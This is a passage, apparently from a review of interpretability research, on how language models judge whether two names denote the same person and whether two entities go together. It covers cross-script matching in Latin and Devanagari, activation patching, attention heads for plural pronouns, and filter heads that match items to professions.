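A question about identity is closer in form to the one about Curie and Bohr than to a comparison of size, because the answer depends on a match. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names refer to the same person. They used 601 pairs, each made up of a person's usual name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname, in Latin script and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. For each pair, they also built one that named two different people, who shared an occupation in 99.8 percent of cases. A model that compared only occupations would therefore wrongly match almost all of these different people.

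With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1 percent of the matching pairs in Latin script but only 8.5 percent in Devanagari. It rejected more than 99 percent of the pairs of different people in both scripts. Gemma-2-2b made the opposite error in Devanagari, where it accepted 91.8 percent of the matching pairs but rejected only 25.2 percent of the pairs of different people.

Much of Qwen's failure came from a general bias toward "no". The researchers added the same constant to the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores for every pair. This alone raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs, from 52.5 to 87.9 percent. The scores therefore already separated most matching pairs from non-matching ones, but the threshold between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place. Someone who asked only whether Curie and Bohr share a profession could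 mistake a bias toward "no" for missing knowledge, or a bias toward "yes" for knowledge.

Resemblance between the names was also a strong cue. A classifier given only five spelling features, such as the number of shared characters, reached 93.3 percent, the same as a linear probe on Qwen's vectors at the second name. Gopal and colleagues then replaced many of the non-matching pairs with pairs of more similar names. The spelling classifier fell to 79.6 percent, while a probe at the question mark still reached 90.8 percent. Qwen's vectors therefore contain information beyond those five features, but this could be finer spelling patterns or familiarity with a name rather than knowledge of who the person is.

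To find where the answer can be changed, the team selected pairs that Qwen got wrong in Devanagari but right when at least one name was in Latin script, and patched vectors from the successful run into the failed one. In layers 10 to 18, patching the second name raised the lead of "yes" over "no" by 2.66 to 3.16 logits, depending on the language of the question, while patching the first name changed it by at most 0.27. The second position still mattered more when the names swapped places, so the effect is not tied to a particular name. Attention heads can first read both names at the second name, so it is a natural place to compare them. In Marathi, patching attention outputs there had about ten times the effect of patching MLP outputs.

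These tests used only 12 to 24 pairs per language. They also don't show that the first name is unimportant, because changing its vector later would have little effect if heads at the second name had already taken information from it before layer 10. In Marathi, vectors from the right person's Latin names raised the lead of "yes" by 2.09 logits more than vectors from another person's did, but in Hindi and English there was no clear difference. Part of the effect may therefore come from replacing an unfamiliar-looking name with a familiar-looking one, whoever it belongs to.

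Gopal and colleagues also added a vector at the second name in each layer, using the same vectors for all pairs. In Marathi, this raised recognition of new matching pairs from 6.5 to 33.5 percent, while accuracy on pairs naming different people was still 98.5 percent. But the averaged scores separated matching from non-matching pairs hardly any better than before. The vectors mostly shifted the threshold for calling a pair a match, so an edit at the second name can increase recognition without improving the comparison itself.

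### Whether two entities go together

A model also has to determine how two entities relate when it predicts a pronoun for them. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, used sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which can continue with either "them" or "her". They varied whether Mary's companion was another named person, a relative or an object, and whether "and" or "with" joined the two.

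| Phrase | Estimated probability of plural minus singular pronoun |
|---|---|
| Mary and David | 0.33 |
| Mary and her brother | 0.13 |
| Mary and her bike | −0.53 |
| Mary with David | −0.34 |

The values are calculated from the regression coefficients. A plural pronoun became less likely as the two entities became less alike in kind, as psycholinguists have also found in people. However, the experiments used verbs such as "waved at", so the model may avoid "them" after "her bike" because people rarely wave at bicycles, without comparing the bike with Mary. The smaller difference between David and "her brother" doesn't have this problem, but since both are people, it may reflect how the sentence describes the companion.

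In Qwen3-1.7B, the team traced the choice to a small set of attention heads. Two heads in layer 23 read from the two entities just before the model writes the pronoun. The more they attended to the second entity relative to the first, the more the model favoured "them". A head in layer 17 supplied information to these two heads. It attended to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", but when the second entity was a bike, it attended only to the words before "bike". Patching what the layer 23 heads read at the second entity strongly reduced the probability of "them", while patching the vectors that direct their attention from the final position did not. As with the two scripts, information about the pair was available at the second entity. However, the heads had to distinguish a sister from a bicycle, which is a much coarser distinction than that between a physicist and a chemist.

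### Shared professions and nationalities

No published study appears to have used measurements inside a language model to test whether it compares the professions or nationalities of two named people. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They gave Llama-70B a list followed by a request to find the item of a certain kind, such as the actor among several people. Certain attention heads in the middle layers attend from the end of the prompt to the matching item. A head's attention from one position to another depends on the dot product of a query vector computed at the first position and a key vector computed at the second. In these heads, the query represents the requested category.

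The team confirmed this by patching these heads' queries from a request for an actor into a prompt with a different list and request. The model then tended to choose the actor in the new list. Although the team had identified the heads using categories of objects such as fruit, the transfer worked in 83.6 percent of cases with professions. It worked in 50.4 percent with nationalities and only 4.1 percent with rhyming words.

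A similar head could compare Curie with Bohr. If Bohr's vector, rather than a word in the request, supplied the query "physicist", the head would attend to Curie when her key matched. The dot product would multiply the query and key, which a sum of separate contributions can't do. But Sen Sharma and colleagues always named the category, so they didn't test whether one person's profession can serve as the query for another's. They also found that these heads matter less when the request comes before the list. The model can then mark each item as a match or not while reading it. It can't do this for Curie in a question that names her before Bohr.

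Research on similarity judgments covers common words and objects rather than named people. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared representations derived from language models with people's choices of the odd one out among three things. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) extracted such choices from the layers of several models. Its examples suggest that models more often group words by type, as with "cat" and "rat", while people sometimes group them by association, as with "cat" and "meow". The paper draws no firm conclusion from so few examples. If the same tendency applied to named people, a model would be more likely to group Curie with Bohr than with radium. It could do this based on the two physicists' overall resemblance, without retrieving "physicist" for either.
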